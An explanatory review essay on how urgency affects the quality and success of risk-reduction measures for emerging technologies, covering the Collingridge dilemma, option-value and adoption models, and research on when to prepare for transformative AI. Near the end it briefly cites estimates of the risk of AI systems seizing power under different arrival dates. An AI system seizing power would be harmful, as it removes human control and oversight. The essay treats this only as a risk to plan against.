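# How urgency affects the quality and success of risk reduction for emerging technologies

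## What the disagreement is about

Risk-reduction strategies are the laws, treaties, company safety plans, research programmes and moratoria (agreed or ordered halts to an activity, usually temporary) that governments, companies and researchers use to try to lower the dangers of new technologies. People often work on these strategies with a sense of urgency, meaning the belief, right or wrong, that action after some date will come too late or do much less good. People disagree about how that belief affects the work.

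One claim is that haste produces bad safety measures. People in a hurry gather less information and hear fewer objections, so they address the wrong danger, and their measures are hard to undo once agencies and firms have built routines around them. The opposing claim is that when a technology moves fast, action works only for a short period, before the technology is everywhere or the harm has happened, so an imperfect measure taken in time is worth more than a good one taken later.

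Haste may make a risk-reduction measure worse, yet acting quickly may still be better than waiting, so both claims can be true. The disagreement is then about whether the loss in quality would outweigh the loss from delay. The loss from delay depends on whether there is only a short period in which to act.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The best-known statement of the problem comes from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology. He argued that people can still control a technology in its early stages, but they cannot yet know enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

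A technology's effects are hard to predict early on because the technology is still changing, and its effects appear only once people have bought it and changed their habits around it. Later the effects are clear, but the technology is hard to change because other technologies depend on it and firms and workers have an interest in keeping it. Collingridge called this entrenchment. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (Liebert and Schmidt, 2010) compares an entrenched technology to a train on a track.

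Those who fear hasty rules can point to how little is known about a technology early on, while those who want to act early can point to how hard it is to change once entrenched. Collingridge himself recommended decisions that people could correct cheaply, rather than either haste or delay. Genus and Stirling explain that he defined "control cost" as the cost of remedying a mistaken decision, and that when nobody could know this cost in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs, so that a mistake would waste little. He distrusted technologies with long lead times, very large units, heavy capital needs and specialised infrastructure. Liebert and Schmidt object that applying his criteria strictly could put an end to new technologies altogether.

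Collingridge's question about technologies also applies to safety measures. A rule that expires after two years and that a single agency can amend is easy to correct, so writing it quickly risks little, whereas a treaty that needs every signatory's consent to change is hard to correct. The objection that hurried measures are hard to undo is therefore partly an objection to the type of measure, and it is much weaker against a temporary rule.

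Taken literally, the dilemma implies that nobody can ever control a technology well, and the history since 1980 does not support this. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and groups the successes into three broad types. The first, which includes most of the major successes, involves familiar dangers. A new technology can cause a known kind of harm, as when a new kind of factory emits a pollutant whose effects chemists already understand. Even in these cases, control often came late and then caught up, as when industrial countries put millions of polluting cars on the road and later reduced their emissions. The second type consists of complex systems such as civil aviation, where engineers and operators built in precaution at every level without fully understanding the risks. The third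 is scientific research that some experts feared could end in catastrophe, where public funders have strong means of controlling the work.

According to the article, when control arrives late, as it did with cars, catching up works only if no sudden collapse or irreversible change happens in the meantime. Much of the dispute over urgency is about whether this condition holds. If late action can still repair the situation, waiting for a better measure means some extra years of harm, which may be large but is limited. But a better measure that arrives after an irreversible change has no value, however well drafted it is.

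According to the same article, the tension between knowledge and control is worst when scientists discover a new mechanism of harm in something already in wide use (such as the thinning of the ozone layer by chlorofluorocarbons), when the danger depends mostly on how people choose to use a technology, and when the technology has no clear boundary. The article includes artificial intelligence, synthetic biology and climate engineering among these loosely defined technologies. Rules for them can easily cover too much or too little. Legislators who tried to ban cloning and stem-cell research drew clumsy boundaries, and researchers' ordinary advances soon fell outside them. The article attributes this failure to poor definition, so the example supports the case against haste only if the drafters would have used more time to find a better definition.

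### The evidence dilemma

A recent case is general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) aims to help governments with what it calls the "evidence dilemma". It draws on more than 100 experts, including an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. According to the report, the leading systems improve from month to month, while evidence about their dangers accumulates slowly and a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. Policymakers who act on thin evidence may adopt measures that do nothing or do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to those dangers.

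Bengio and colleagues give an example of how a rule can become outdated. Some current rules apply to an AI model based on how much computing power its developer used to train it. Developers have since found ways to make models more capable by using more computing power to work through intermediate steps before answering. A threshold based only on training compute may miss that gain. Waiting would not obviously have produced a better threshold, though, since a technical change could also make a rule written three years later outdated.

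Collingridge's dilemma is about a technology becoming entrenched, but Bengio and colleagues' evidence dilemma includes the risk that an ineffective intervention becomes entrenched too. The risk they see in waiting is exposure to harm in the meantime, which leaves open whether late action would still work. They make no policy recommendations and do not rank the two risks, so the dilemma as they state it is not an argument for or against hurrying.

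In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, argue that preparation for harms severe enough to damage humanity as a whole has to come before clear evidence. In their view, nobody can wait to see such a harm happen before deciding how to prevent it. They find it plausible that developers will build powerful AI systems by 2030. Some approaches to safety might offer strong theoretical guarantees but not be ready in time, while rougher ones based on trial and observation are ready sooner. Shah and colleagues mainly choose measures that developers can add quickly to the way they already build AI.

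This is a practical version of the case for acting now, and it depends heavily on the date. Shah and colleagues say they are highly uncertain about that date, and how fast AI is advancing is a separate question with its own evidence. Although they think time may be very short, they leave the more speculative dangers, such as new risks from systems far beyond human ability, to later research.

### Starting early and working in a hurry

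Liebert and Schmidt identify three assumptions in the Collingridge dilemma, about time, knowledge and power, and note that Collingridge was not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean. This vagueness causes some problems because arguments about urgency often confuse starting early with hurrying. Starting early means beginning work long before the danger arrives, while hurrying means doing the work in less time than it needs, whenever it begins.

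A hypothetical household battery is safe when it leaves the factory, but its cells can catch fire after about eight years. A fire-safety board needs eighteen months to test cells, compare designs and hear from builders. If the board begins in the first year of sales and takes the full eighteen months, its rule is early and careful. If it begins that same year but copies the rule for an older battery because a minister wants something to announce in six weeks, its rule is early and hurried. If it begins only in the ninth year, after a block of flats has burned down, and writes a rule in six weeks, its rule is late and hurried.

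The urgency in this story is real, since a rule that arrives after the eighth year comes too late for the oldest batteries. But the board is under no time pressure in the first year. Time pressure means having less time for a task than careful work would take, and eighteen months of work would leave several years to spare. The minister's six-week limit is an imposed deadline, unrelated to when the cells fail. If a newspaper had wrongly convinced the board that cells fail after two months, the board would have hurried because of perceived urgency and done worse work for no benefit.

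Imposed time pressure can come from competitors as well as ministers. Bengio and colleagues describe how an AI company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. This pressure leaves the company's safety staff less time, even though the rival's release date is not evidence of when a danger will arrive.

Evidence that hurried work is worse is, if anything, a reason to start early. Even when a danger is near, people who begin soon enough may still have time to be careful, so its nearness alone doesn't show that anyone should hurry. The plan by Shah and colleagues is partly an attempt to combine an early start with careful work, by preparing measures now that developers could apply at short notice.

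A board that starts early still lacks some evidence, because no eight-year-old cells exist in the first year of sales. It can only age some cells artificially and hope that the result is similar. A board that starts late can no longer choose the careful early rule. In the ninth year, it has to choose between a six-week rule and a rule that arrives eighteen months later, with fires in the meantime. Critics of hurried measures sometimes compare them with work that should have begun years before, which does not help the board make that choice.

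### What counts as a good measure

Calling a risk-reduction strategy "good" can mean several things. Procedural quality is how carefully people made the decision, including what information they gathered, which options they compared, and whether they heard objections. Outcome quality is whether the decision contained errors or caused harm. Success is whether the strategy reduced the danger it targeted, compared with what would have happened without it.

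A plan's success does not depend only on how carefully it was made. The battery board might do every test and then watch manufacturers switch to a chemistry that its rule does not cover. It might also rush, copy its rule from the older battery, and succeed because the rule requires a steel casing that happens to contain the new fires. Success and outcome quality can also differ. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts civil aviation and nuclear power among the well-managed technologies because of their layers of redundant safeguards, but allows that some of those safeguards may be ineffective or too costly.

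How carefully a measure was chosen doesn't always match how well it works, mainly because of luck and ignorance. Even careful people can only consider what somebody knows or can find out. When there is little to find out, extra months of deliberation help little, so haste does little harm. Haste does more harm when a few more tests would have shown that the measure was aimed at the wrong thing.

Cases in which nothing went wrong are especially hard to judge. In the 1970s, biologists halted some early experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms), in the episode that led to the Asilomar conference, and resumed under tighter laboratory rules. Physicists later examined whether new particle colliders could set off a process that would destroy the Earth, and then went ahead. No catastrophe followed in either case. *Social Control of Technological Risks*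 offers two readings: the reviews may have been responsible risk assessment, or knowledge may have been so poor that they were closer to a ritual, and humanity gambled and was lucky. The outcome alone doesn't show which reading is right, because if the danger was never real, the same thing would have happened with no review at all.

For the same reason, no single kind of evidence can show how urgency affects success. Researchers can use a formal model to work out when option value, the worth of keeping a choice open until people know more, outweighs the disadvantages of delay, but somebody still has to check whether the model's assumptions hold. Experiments can isolate the effect of time pressure by randomly giving some people less time than others, but they usually involve small decisions with much less at stake than a treaty. Studies of regulators working to deadlines are the best evidence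 on outcome quality because they cover real decisions and the errors discovered afterwards, though an imposed deadline may affect people differently from a real danger. Case histories can cover a strategy from the first worry to the eventual result, but historians cannot rerun events at a different speed, and the famous cases may not be typical. Forecasts are evidence on whether the urgency is real, but not on whether hurrying helps. They matter a great deal for AI because the evidence on dangers from future capabilities, as Bengio and colleagues describe it, consists of modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theory.

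## Models of acting now or waiting to learn

Since the 1970s economists have modelled the choice between acting now and waiting, mostly with environmental damage in mind. In these models some harm is permanent, and nobody yet knows how likely or how large it is. A decision-maker, whom economists usually call the planner, chooses what to do today while expecting to learn more about the harm later.

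### Option value

Suppose a government can flood a valley to make a reservoir. There is a one in two chance that the valley contains something irreplaceable, and surveyors will find out within a year. Flooding brings a net gain of 10 if the valley is ordinary and a net loss of 8 if it isn't. Flooding now is worth 1 on average, so it passes a simple cost-benefit test. If the government waits for the survey, it can choose to flood only if the valley is ordinary, which is worth 5 on average, minus the benefits lost during a year without the reservoir. Before subtracting that loss, waiting is worth 4 more than flooding now. This difference is the option value of leaving the valley alone, which exists because the government can still flood the valley later but couldn't undo the damage if it flooded now.

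*Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) summarises the general result that somebody who expects to learn more should take stronger measures against irreversible risks than somebody who doesn't. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published this result in 1974, and Claude Henry published it separately the same year.

Option value favours whichever choice is easier to undo, so it supports early safety measures only when the harm is harder to reverse than the measure against it. If a regulator makes every factory install expensive filters and the pollutant turns out to be harmless, the money can't be recovered. Gollier and colleagues credit the economist Charles Kolstad with the observation that safety measures can be irreversible too. They also quote the United Nations' climate science panel, which in 1995 weighed the risk that cutting emissions fast would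 scrap power stations for nothing against the risk that cutting them slowly would mean scrapping even more later.

### A worked example

In a simple model, a technology has a 0.3 probability of being dangerous, and if it is, it will do harm worth 100. A safety measure costs 20 and prevents all of the harm if the government adopts it now. If the government waits, it will learn whether the technology is dangerous and pay the 20 only if it is. But the measure will then prevent only a share, s, of the harm, because it will be too late to prevent the rest.

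Acting now costs 20 for certain. Never acting costs 0.3 × 100 = 30 on average. Waiting costs an average of 0.3 × 20 = 6 for the measure, plus 30(1 − s) for the harm that late action fails to prevent. The total is 6 if late action works perfectly (s = 1), and it is below 20 if s exceeds about 0.53. The government should therefore wait if late action would still prevent more than about half of the harm.

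Suppose the government can act today only in a hurry, and the hurried measure prevents 80% of the harm. Its expected cost is 20 + 0.3 × 20 = 26, and waiting becomes the better choice once s exceeds about 0.33. Haste therefore weakens the case for acting now, but if late action would prevent only a quarter of the harm (s = 0.25), waiting would cost 28.5, and the government should still choose the hurried measure.

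The government may also be able to spend 3 now on preparation, such as training inspectors and drafting a rule that it doesn't yet apply. Suppose this raises s from 0.3 to 0.8. Preparing and then waiting costs 3 + 6 + 30 × 0.2 = 15, less than any other choice.

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Never act | 30 |
| Wait without preparing (s = 0.3) | 27 |
| Act now with a hurried measure | 26 |
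| Act now with a careful measure | 20 |
| Prepare, then wait (s = 0.8) | 15 |

Reversibility can matter as much as care. If the government can repeal its measure and recover half the cost when the technology proves harmless, the careful measure costs 20 − 0.7 × 10 = 13 on average and the hurried one costs 19. A hurried measure that the government can half undo is therefore slightly cheaper than a careful one that it can't undo, which costs 20. This is a numerical version of Collingridge's preference for decisions that are cheap to correct. The saving depends on the government repealing the measure once the danger turns out to be false.

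The result also depends on the probability of danger. If that probability is 0.6 instead of 0.3, waiting is better than careful early action only when s exceeds about 0.87. If it is 0.1, waiting is better at every value of s, because even doing nothing has an expected loss of only 10. People who seem to disagree about how quickly to act may therefore disagree about how dangerous the technology is.

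The example simplifies by assuming that people will learn the truth on a known date, whether or not anyone uses the technology. It also treats a loss of 100 as exactly five times as bad as a loss of 20, though most people are more averse to large losses than that.

### When the prospect of learning justifies more precaution

Gollier and colleagues asked when a risk-averse society should take more precautions because it expects science to progress. They had in mind the precautionary principle. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration's version, lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious and irreversible damage.

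In Gollier and colleagues' model, people consume a good in two periods, and the good may turn out to be toxic. Some of what they consume in the first period is still toxic in the second, as with a gas that builds up in the atmosphere. Any damage occurs in the second period, in proportion to total exposure. Gollier and colleagues compare two economies facing the same risk to find which should consume less in the first period. In one, scientists report new findings between the periods, so people can adjust their second-period consumption, while in the other they learn nothing.

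The prospect of learning makes early sacrifice less attractive, because people can wait for the findings and cut back only if they are bad. But it also makes future exposure more variable, because people will consume much more if the news is good. Cautious people prepare for that added risk by consuming less today.

Which effect is larger depends on the utility function v, which gives people's wellbeing at each level of consumption. Risk aversion, −v″/v′, measures how much people dislike a gamble. Prudence, −v‴/v″, measures how much more they save when their future becomes riskier. Gollier and colleagues show that learning justifies earlier prevention only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion.

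Economists often use a family of utility functions with one parameter γ, called relative risk aversion. For these functions, risk aversion at consumption x is γ/x and prudence is (γ + 1)/x.

The condition then reduces to γ < 1. When γ is 1, a 10% rise in consumption adds the same wellbeing whether people are rich or poor. When γ is above 1, it adds less for the rich. Macroeconomists usually put γ above 1, and at those values the prospect of better science is, in this model, a reason for somewhat less precaution today. Gollier and colleagues call the conditions for the opposite result "quite restrictive but plausible". When they add a constraint that makes past consumption irreversible, people have a further reason to keep options open, but the result of the comparison is basically the same.

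The result compares a society that expects to learn with one that doesn't. If the expected harm is large, both should take strong precautions, so the result shouldn't be read as advice to wait. It implies that expecting to know more soon is not, in general, an argument for acting now or for waiting. The model fits an accumulating pollutant better than a single catastrophe.

### Faster progress and slower adoption

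Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) show in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* that when a technology improves faster, a society can lose less by holding it back.

In their model, every sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, meaning it turns out to have many harmful uses. If the disaster comes, some sectors that have switched can't switch back, and they suffer damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster will come. Each year without one makes it less likely that one will ever come.

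Let O and N be a sector's output with the old and new technologies, growing at rates h and g, and let r be the rate at which society discounts the future. With the technologies equally suited to every sector, a sector should switch when

N − O > μλη × [O/(r − h) + (δ − 1)N/(r − g)].

The left side is the gain from switching today. On the right, μ is the current belief that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector gets stuck. The bracket is the present value of a stuck sector's losses, which are the output it could have had from the old technology and the damage δN beyond what the new technology produces.

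Gradual adoption is best because it limits how many sectors get stuck with the technology while society is still learning about its risks. Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming and assume that, if it is, it will take 20 years on average to arrive. The estimated chance that one is coming then falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40. Adoption therefore starts slowly and speeds up as the estimate falls.

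The present value of a permanent loss depends on r − g, the discount rate minus the new technology's growth rate. Acemoglu and Lensman use a discount rate of 4%. If the technology grows at 2.6% a year, a loss that starts at 1 a year and grows with the technology has a present value of about 71. At 3.8% growth, the same loss has a present value of 500. Faster growth also raises the future benefits, but most of them lie far ahead, so a delay of some years sacrifices little of them. In their calculation, full adoption takes about 40 years at the lower growth rate and almost 60 at the higher one.

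These dates shouldn't be taken as estimates for any real technology. The higher growth rate is very close to the discount rate, which makes the present value of a permanent loss enormous, and Acemoglu and Lensman say that there is huge uncertainty about the parameters. The direction of the effect is more informative, and it depends on assumptions that one can check:

- The damage must be large. If it is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth justifies faster adoption, although adoption should still be gradual. A mere chance of large damage is enough to lengthen the delay.
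- Some sectors must be unable to switch back. If η is zero, the right side of the condition is zero, and a sector should switch as soon as the new technology is better.
- Learning must come with time. If people can learn about the danger only by using the technology, early use in a few sectors may be worth its risk.
- Society must be unable to prevent the harmful uses in some other way. If regulation can prevent them, faster adoption can be best.

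The new technology in this model also improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it, so delay never slows progress. Real developers often learn from customers and pay for research out of sales, which would make delay more harmful than it is in the model.

Acemoglu and Lensman find that firms left to themselves adopt new technologies too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage. Gollier and Treich (2003) likewise conclude that precautionary policies are unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy. One remedy that Acemoglu and Lensman propose is to let low-damage sectors adopt freely while high-damage sectors wait until a set date. By contrast, the economist Joshua Gans argues that tools applied after harm occurs, especially legal liability, outperform advance restrictions in many of the scenarios he models. Liability works only if someone can pay for the harm afterwards,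 so it is a weak tool against national or global disasters.

The planner in Acemoglu and Lensman's model is risk-neutral. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which models AI that might cause human extinction, drops this assumption. When relative risk aversion is above 1, its planner tolerates very little extinction risk, however much AI speeds up growth. At 1 or below, the planner tolerates much more, and tolerance increases with growth. Whether rapid progress can compensate for a risk of extinction therefore depends heavily on risk aversion, which cannot be inferred from forecasts of AI progress.

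### Faster growth and total risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) appear to contradict this in *Existential Risk and Growth*. They argue that faster technological development often makes it less likely that an existential catastrophe ever happens. They define such a catastrophe as human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare.

Their argument begins with "state risk", the danger of living with a given level of technology. Suppose a stage of technology carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year. The total risk is about 9.5% if humanity spends 100 years at that stage, and about 4.9% if it spends 50. Faster technological progress may raise the yearly risk sooner, which makes it look reckless to people at the time, but it also reduces the number of years they spend at each dangerous level.

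This helps only if the yearly danger eventually falls towards zero, since otherwise a catastrophe happens eventually at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect a decline because safety is a luxury. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and their future is worth more, so they give up more consumption for safety. Risk first rises and then falls, in what Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve that economists draw for pollution. In their main model, long-run survival is possible only if γ is above 1 and technical progress makes it feasible to reduce the danger without reducing consumption.

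In their example, γ is 1.5, the current risk is 0.1% a year, and the chance of long-run survival is about 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. The gain is small because the leap only avoids ten years at roughly today's risk.

Their result also requires protective technologies to speed up as much as dangerous ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety tools improve on a fixed schedule, however fast other technology advances. The yearly risk is the technology level multiplied by 1/(1 + t)², where t is time. If technology grows more slowly than t, total risk is finite and humanity may survive. If it grows faster than t, total risk is infinite and catastrophe is certain. Treaties, inspectorates and courts that take years to build are more like these safety tools than like research that speeds up with everything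 else. The alternative to general acceleration is to speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, and *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that even several years of this could be quite valuable if transformative AI is near.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner use "transition risk" to mean the danger that comes from developing a technology rather than from having it, such as the chance that an experiment goes wrong. If doubling the speed of development also doubles the yearly danger, total risk stays the same, because humanity runs the same experiments in half the time. Total risk rises if the yearly danger more than doubles. A good policy response can offset this increase, but in their model it does so only after society has begun to give up consumption for safety, which happens about 25 years from now in their simulation. The offset also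 depends on one safety effort protecting against many experiments at once. Monitoring sewage for new diseases can do this, but protective equipment has to be bought for each laboratory.

In a revised version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". This is a narrower claim than that faster is always safer. If speed reduces state risk but raises transition risk, some speed minimises total risk, and a society could already be above it.

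A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, an online forum discussion, objects that if today's risk is low and the peak ahead is very high, stagnation might be better than continued growth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner would have to reply that even a low annual risk makes catastrophe nearly certain if it lasts forever. This is true, but a permanent risk of 0.01% a year adds up to only about 3% over three centuries. Somebody who cares mainly about the next few centuries could therefore reasonably prefer it to a steep peak, but not somebody who cares about the very long run.

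The conflict with Acemoglu and Lensman is smaller than it first seems, because they ask how quickly people should start using one technology that may be harmful, while Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask how quickly technology as a whole should advance. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say they are not arguing against regulating the use of risky technologies. In their state-risk model, people who expect faster growth should adopt stricter safety policy today, since they have a more valuable future to protect. Both papers therefore give reasons to be more careful with dangerous uses when progress is fast.

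Neither paper lets the speed of progress affect how well the planner decides. Acemoglu and Lensman's planner updates beliefs perfectly, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's adjusts policy instantly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that severe and lasting policy failures could overturn their result, and they cite work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley arguing that actual policy on existential risk is far from optimal. If rapid progress leads governments to make worse decisions, both models omit a harm of speed, and experiments and case studies are needed to estimate its size.

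### Preparing without restricting yet

In the worked example, the cheapest choice was to prepare and wait. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI propose such a policy for AI, in which governments avoid heavy regulation for now while quickly building the ability to regulate well.

Their case has four premises. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, may arrive within ten years. Nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to control it. Its military importance means it will need some government oversight. The institutions to provide that oversight take years to build, so governments can't wait until the need is obvious to start. Because of this last premise, the proposal calls for building institutions soon, though restrictions can wait.

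Winter and Bullock argue that governments should require AI companies to report on their most capable systems, protect employees who disclose dangers, test systems themselves, help companies guard against theft, and hire many more technical experts. They also favour rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs, and definitions that an agency can update. They give the example of SB 1047, a 2024 Californian bill that would have covered only AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it, and within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Changing the bill's threshold would have required a new law, whereas an agency could have changed its own definition much sooner.

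They argue that these measures would barely slow innovation, so their main cost is public money, and that governments should spend an almost unlimited amount on them. This conclusion goes further than their premises support, because preparation also requires skilled staff and political attention, which are scarce even for a government with an unlimited budget.

Winter and Bullock accept that preparation is no longer enough if transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing. They report that the United States and the European Union are both struggling to hire qualified people. They estimate that an American proposal to make AI developers report safety information would have required about five companies to send an email every few months, but it lapsed after a change of president. In the worked example, if preparation has a chance q of failing and leaving s at 0.3, the expected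 cost of preparing and waiting becomes 15 + 15q. This is less than the cost of careful action now if q is below one third, and less than the cost of hurried action now if q is below about 0.73. The case for preparing and waiting is therefore much stronger for a government that can only act in haste than for one that could already write a good rule.

A prepared government must also be able to act. Winter and Bullock cite the fact that the United States Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023 as a reason not to block state AI laws before a federal framework exists. This slowness is also a problem for their own plan, because well-informed officials may still have to wait for Congress. Broader emergency powers would shorten that wait, but Winter and Bullock deliberately leave them out because a government could use them to punish opponents or entrench itself. Legislators could avoid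 some of the delay by passing conditional rules in advance, but they would have to define the triggering event before knowing what the danger looks like.

The other worry is capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees. An agency that depends on those companies for information and recruits from their staff may be slow to conclude that it is time for restrictions. Companies that dislike regulation can also support preparation because it postpones anything stricter. Early restrictions are vulnerable to corporate influence too. In another paper, Gollier and Treich warn that interested parties can exploit a lack of scientific evidence, and that the precautionary principle can become a cover for protectionism. Winter and Bullock rely on oversight by elected politicians, which helps less if the same companies lobby those politicians.

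Capture would reduce the share of harm that later action prevents. If preparation costs 3, that share must be at least about 0.63 for preparing and waiting to beat careful action now. A government could test its preparations against such a figure before relying on them, for example with an exercise that measures how long its agency takes to detect a dangerous system and order a company to withdraw it.

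## Models of spreading effort when the date is unknown

Preparing for a danger means deciding which work to staff and fund first. The right choice depends partly on when the danger will arrive, which nobody knows. Researchers who model this problem mostly study existential risks, and AI is their main example.

### Work that is better done late

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), an essay for the Global Priorities Project, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued that an hour of work can be worth much more in one decade than another. His main reason for delaying work is nearsightedness, his term for the difficulty of telling what form a distant danger will take or how to prevent it. A researcher who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may find that AI wasn't the main danger, that she studied the wrong part of it, or that other researchers would have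 solved the problem anyway. Later researchers may also have better tools. Holding back some effort therefore has option value.

Other work is more valuable early. If a movement is training specialists for the wrong problem, finding out sooner saves more years of misdirected effort. Ord called this kind of work course setting. Education, better organisation and political influence, which he grouped as self-improvement, also bring benefits for longer when acquired sooner. Growth can matter even more. Money in the stock market might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades, whereas Ord thought an early hour spent recruiting people could produce a hundred hours of later work. He warned that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.

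Some tasks also have to be done in order, which Ord called serial depth. Builders can't put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, and hiring more builders doesn't change that. If a safety problem needs a long series of discoveries, people should start on it early. Ord was least certain about this factor, because the business examples he knew spanned a couple of years at most.

Ord concluded that people should spend the next decade mainly on choosing a direction and building general resources, and leave most research on specific dangers until later. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and that work on growth or direction could produce ten times as much value. He guessed these figures rather than deriving them from a model. He also allowed for some early research, since it can show whether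 a danger is credible, win academic respect and attract recruits.

Nearsightedness is a reason not to write detailed rules for a distant danger into laws and safety plans. It is a much weaker objection to the kind of preparation Winter and Bullock recommend, because inspectors and technical experts can work on whatever danger appears.

Ord's advice depended on the dates he used, which were then about 25 to 35 years away. In a survey of 174 experts, the median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, and among the "Top 100" AI researchers it was 2050.

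Growth in resources is worth much less if only five years are left. The effective altruism community, which funds and staffs much of the work on the transition to advanced AI, has grown by about 10–25% a year, according to *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note from the research organisation Forethought. At 10% a year, the community's resources would multiply by about 17 in thirty years but by only 1.6 in five. Even at 25% a year, they would only triple in five years.

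Nearsightedness also matters less when the danger is near, because researchers can study systems that are more like the dangerous ones. Serial depth becomes more important, because a research programme with five successive two-year stages can't finish in five years, however many people join it. If the dates are much nearer, Ord's reasoning therefore supports more direct work now and implies that some slow projects are already too late.

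### Extra effort for early dates

Ord's argument mostly treats the arrival date as roughly known. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, allowed for a wide range of dates and found a stronger case for direct research. Only people working today can prepare for a danger that arrives soon, but many more people will have time to prepare for one that arrives in fifty years. If extra work has diminishing returns, it will achieve more if the danger comes soon, because fewer people will have worked on the problem.

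Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, compared two scenarios. In S, roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years, and in L it arrives 20 to 70 years from now. He assumed that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the work done. Going from 100 to 200 researcher-years then helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. One more unit of work adds an amount proportional to 1/r, where r is all the work that people will have done by the time they need the solution. The value v of extra work on the two scenarios compares as follows:

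v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S).

Here p is the probability of the scenario, and n is how relevant today's work will be to it, which accounts for nearsightedness.

Suppose a danger has a 20% chance of arriving early and an 80% chance of arriving late, and each doubling of research adds 10 percentage points to the chance of preventing it. Researchers will have done 100 researcher-years of work by the early date and 1,000 by the late one. Ten more researcher-years aimed at the early date raise the chance of success there by about 1.4 points, which adds about 0.28 points overall after weighting by the 20% probability. The same work aimed at the late date raises the chance of success there by only 0.14 points, which adds about 0.11 overall. Extra work on the early date is therefore worth about 2.4 times as much, even though that date is only a quarter as likely.

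Each additional person preparing for the early date adds less benefit than the one before. In this example, extra work on the two dates becomes equally valuable when the early total reaches about 250 researcher-years, a quarter of the late total. The early date should get so much of today's effort only because future researchers will do most of the work for the late one. If the late total were only 300 researcher-years, extra work on the late date would already be worth more (about 0.38 points).

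Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at his institute. The medians were 0.22 for the ratio of probabilities, 1.5 for relevance and 10 for total work, which made work aimed at AI arriving soon about three times as valuable as work aimed at it arriving later. But the researchers disagreed widely, and the overall ratio ranges from about 0.1 using the lowest estimate for each term to about 150 using the highest.

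This model assumes that today's work doesn't change how much work other people do later. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, in which work attracts more work and the total grows exponentially, so that a 1% increase today is still a 1% increase when people need the solution. The value of working on a scenario then depends on how likely it is and how much work it has received so far. With the median estimates, work on the early scenario is about 0.66 times (0.22 × 3) as valuable as work on the later one. He thought reality was somewhere between the two assumptions, and he concluded only that both kinds of work were of broadly similar value and that the early scenario probably deserved more attention than it was getting.

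The model is about which date to prepare for, and it doesn't show that people should sacrifice care for speed. It may still imply some loss of quality. Cotton-Barratt suggested that people preparing for an early date might have to guess what kind of AI will arrive and solve only some cases, while a more comprehensive approach might be better if they had longer. They may also look foolish. If early arrival has a 1% chance, their work will seem wasted 99 times out of 100, and people may take later warnings less seriously. He thought they could guard against this.

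Forethought questions whether early dates deserve extra effort, comparing scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Extra work is more valuable in the 2027 scenario because fewer people will have worked on the problem and the risk of AI systems seizing power is higher. But later dates give people longer to build up money and knowledge. Forethought also estimates that, if people avoid an AI takeover, the future would be 30–50% more valuable with automation in 2035 than in 2027, mainly because a very early transition is more likely to concentrate power in a few hands. Work aimed at 2027 would therefore have to reduce takeover risk by 30–50% more than work aimed at 2035 to be equally valuable. Experienced researchers who can start immediately might achieve this, but donors might do better to aim at a somewhat later date, since few projects can spend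 tens of billions of dollars well at short notice. Forethought calls this a rough note, and its estimates of how good different futures would be are especially uncertain.

### Planning for a wide spread of dates

In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord gave 2038 as his median date for AI that transforms the world. That date is close to the survey median he had used in his 2014 essay, but by 2026 it was only twelve years away. He gave an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years and argued that people should plan for the whole range instead of choosing one date.

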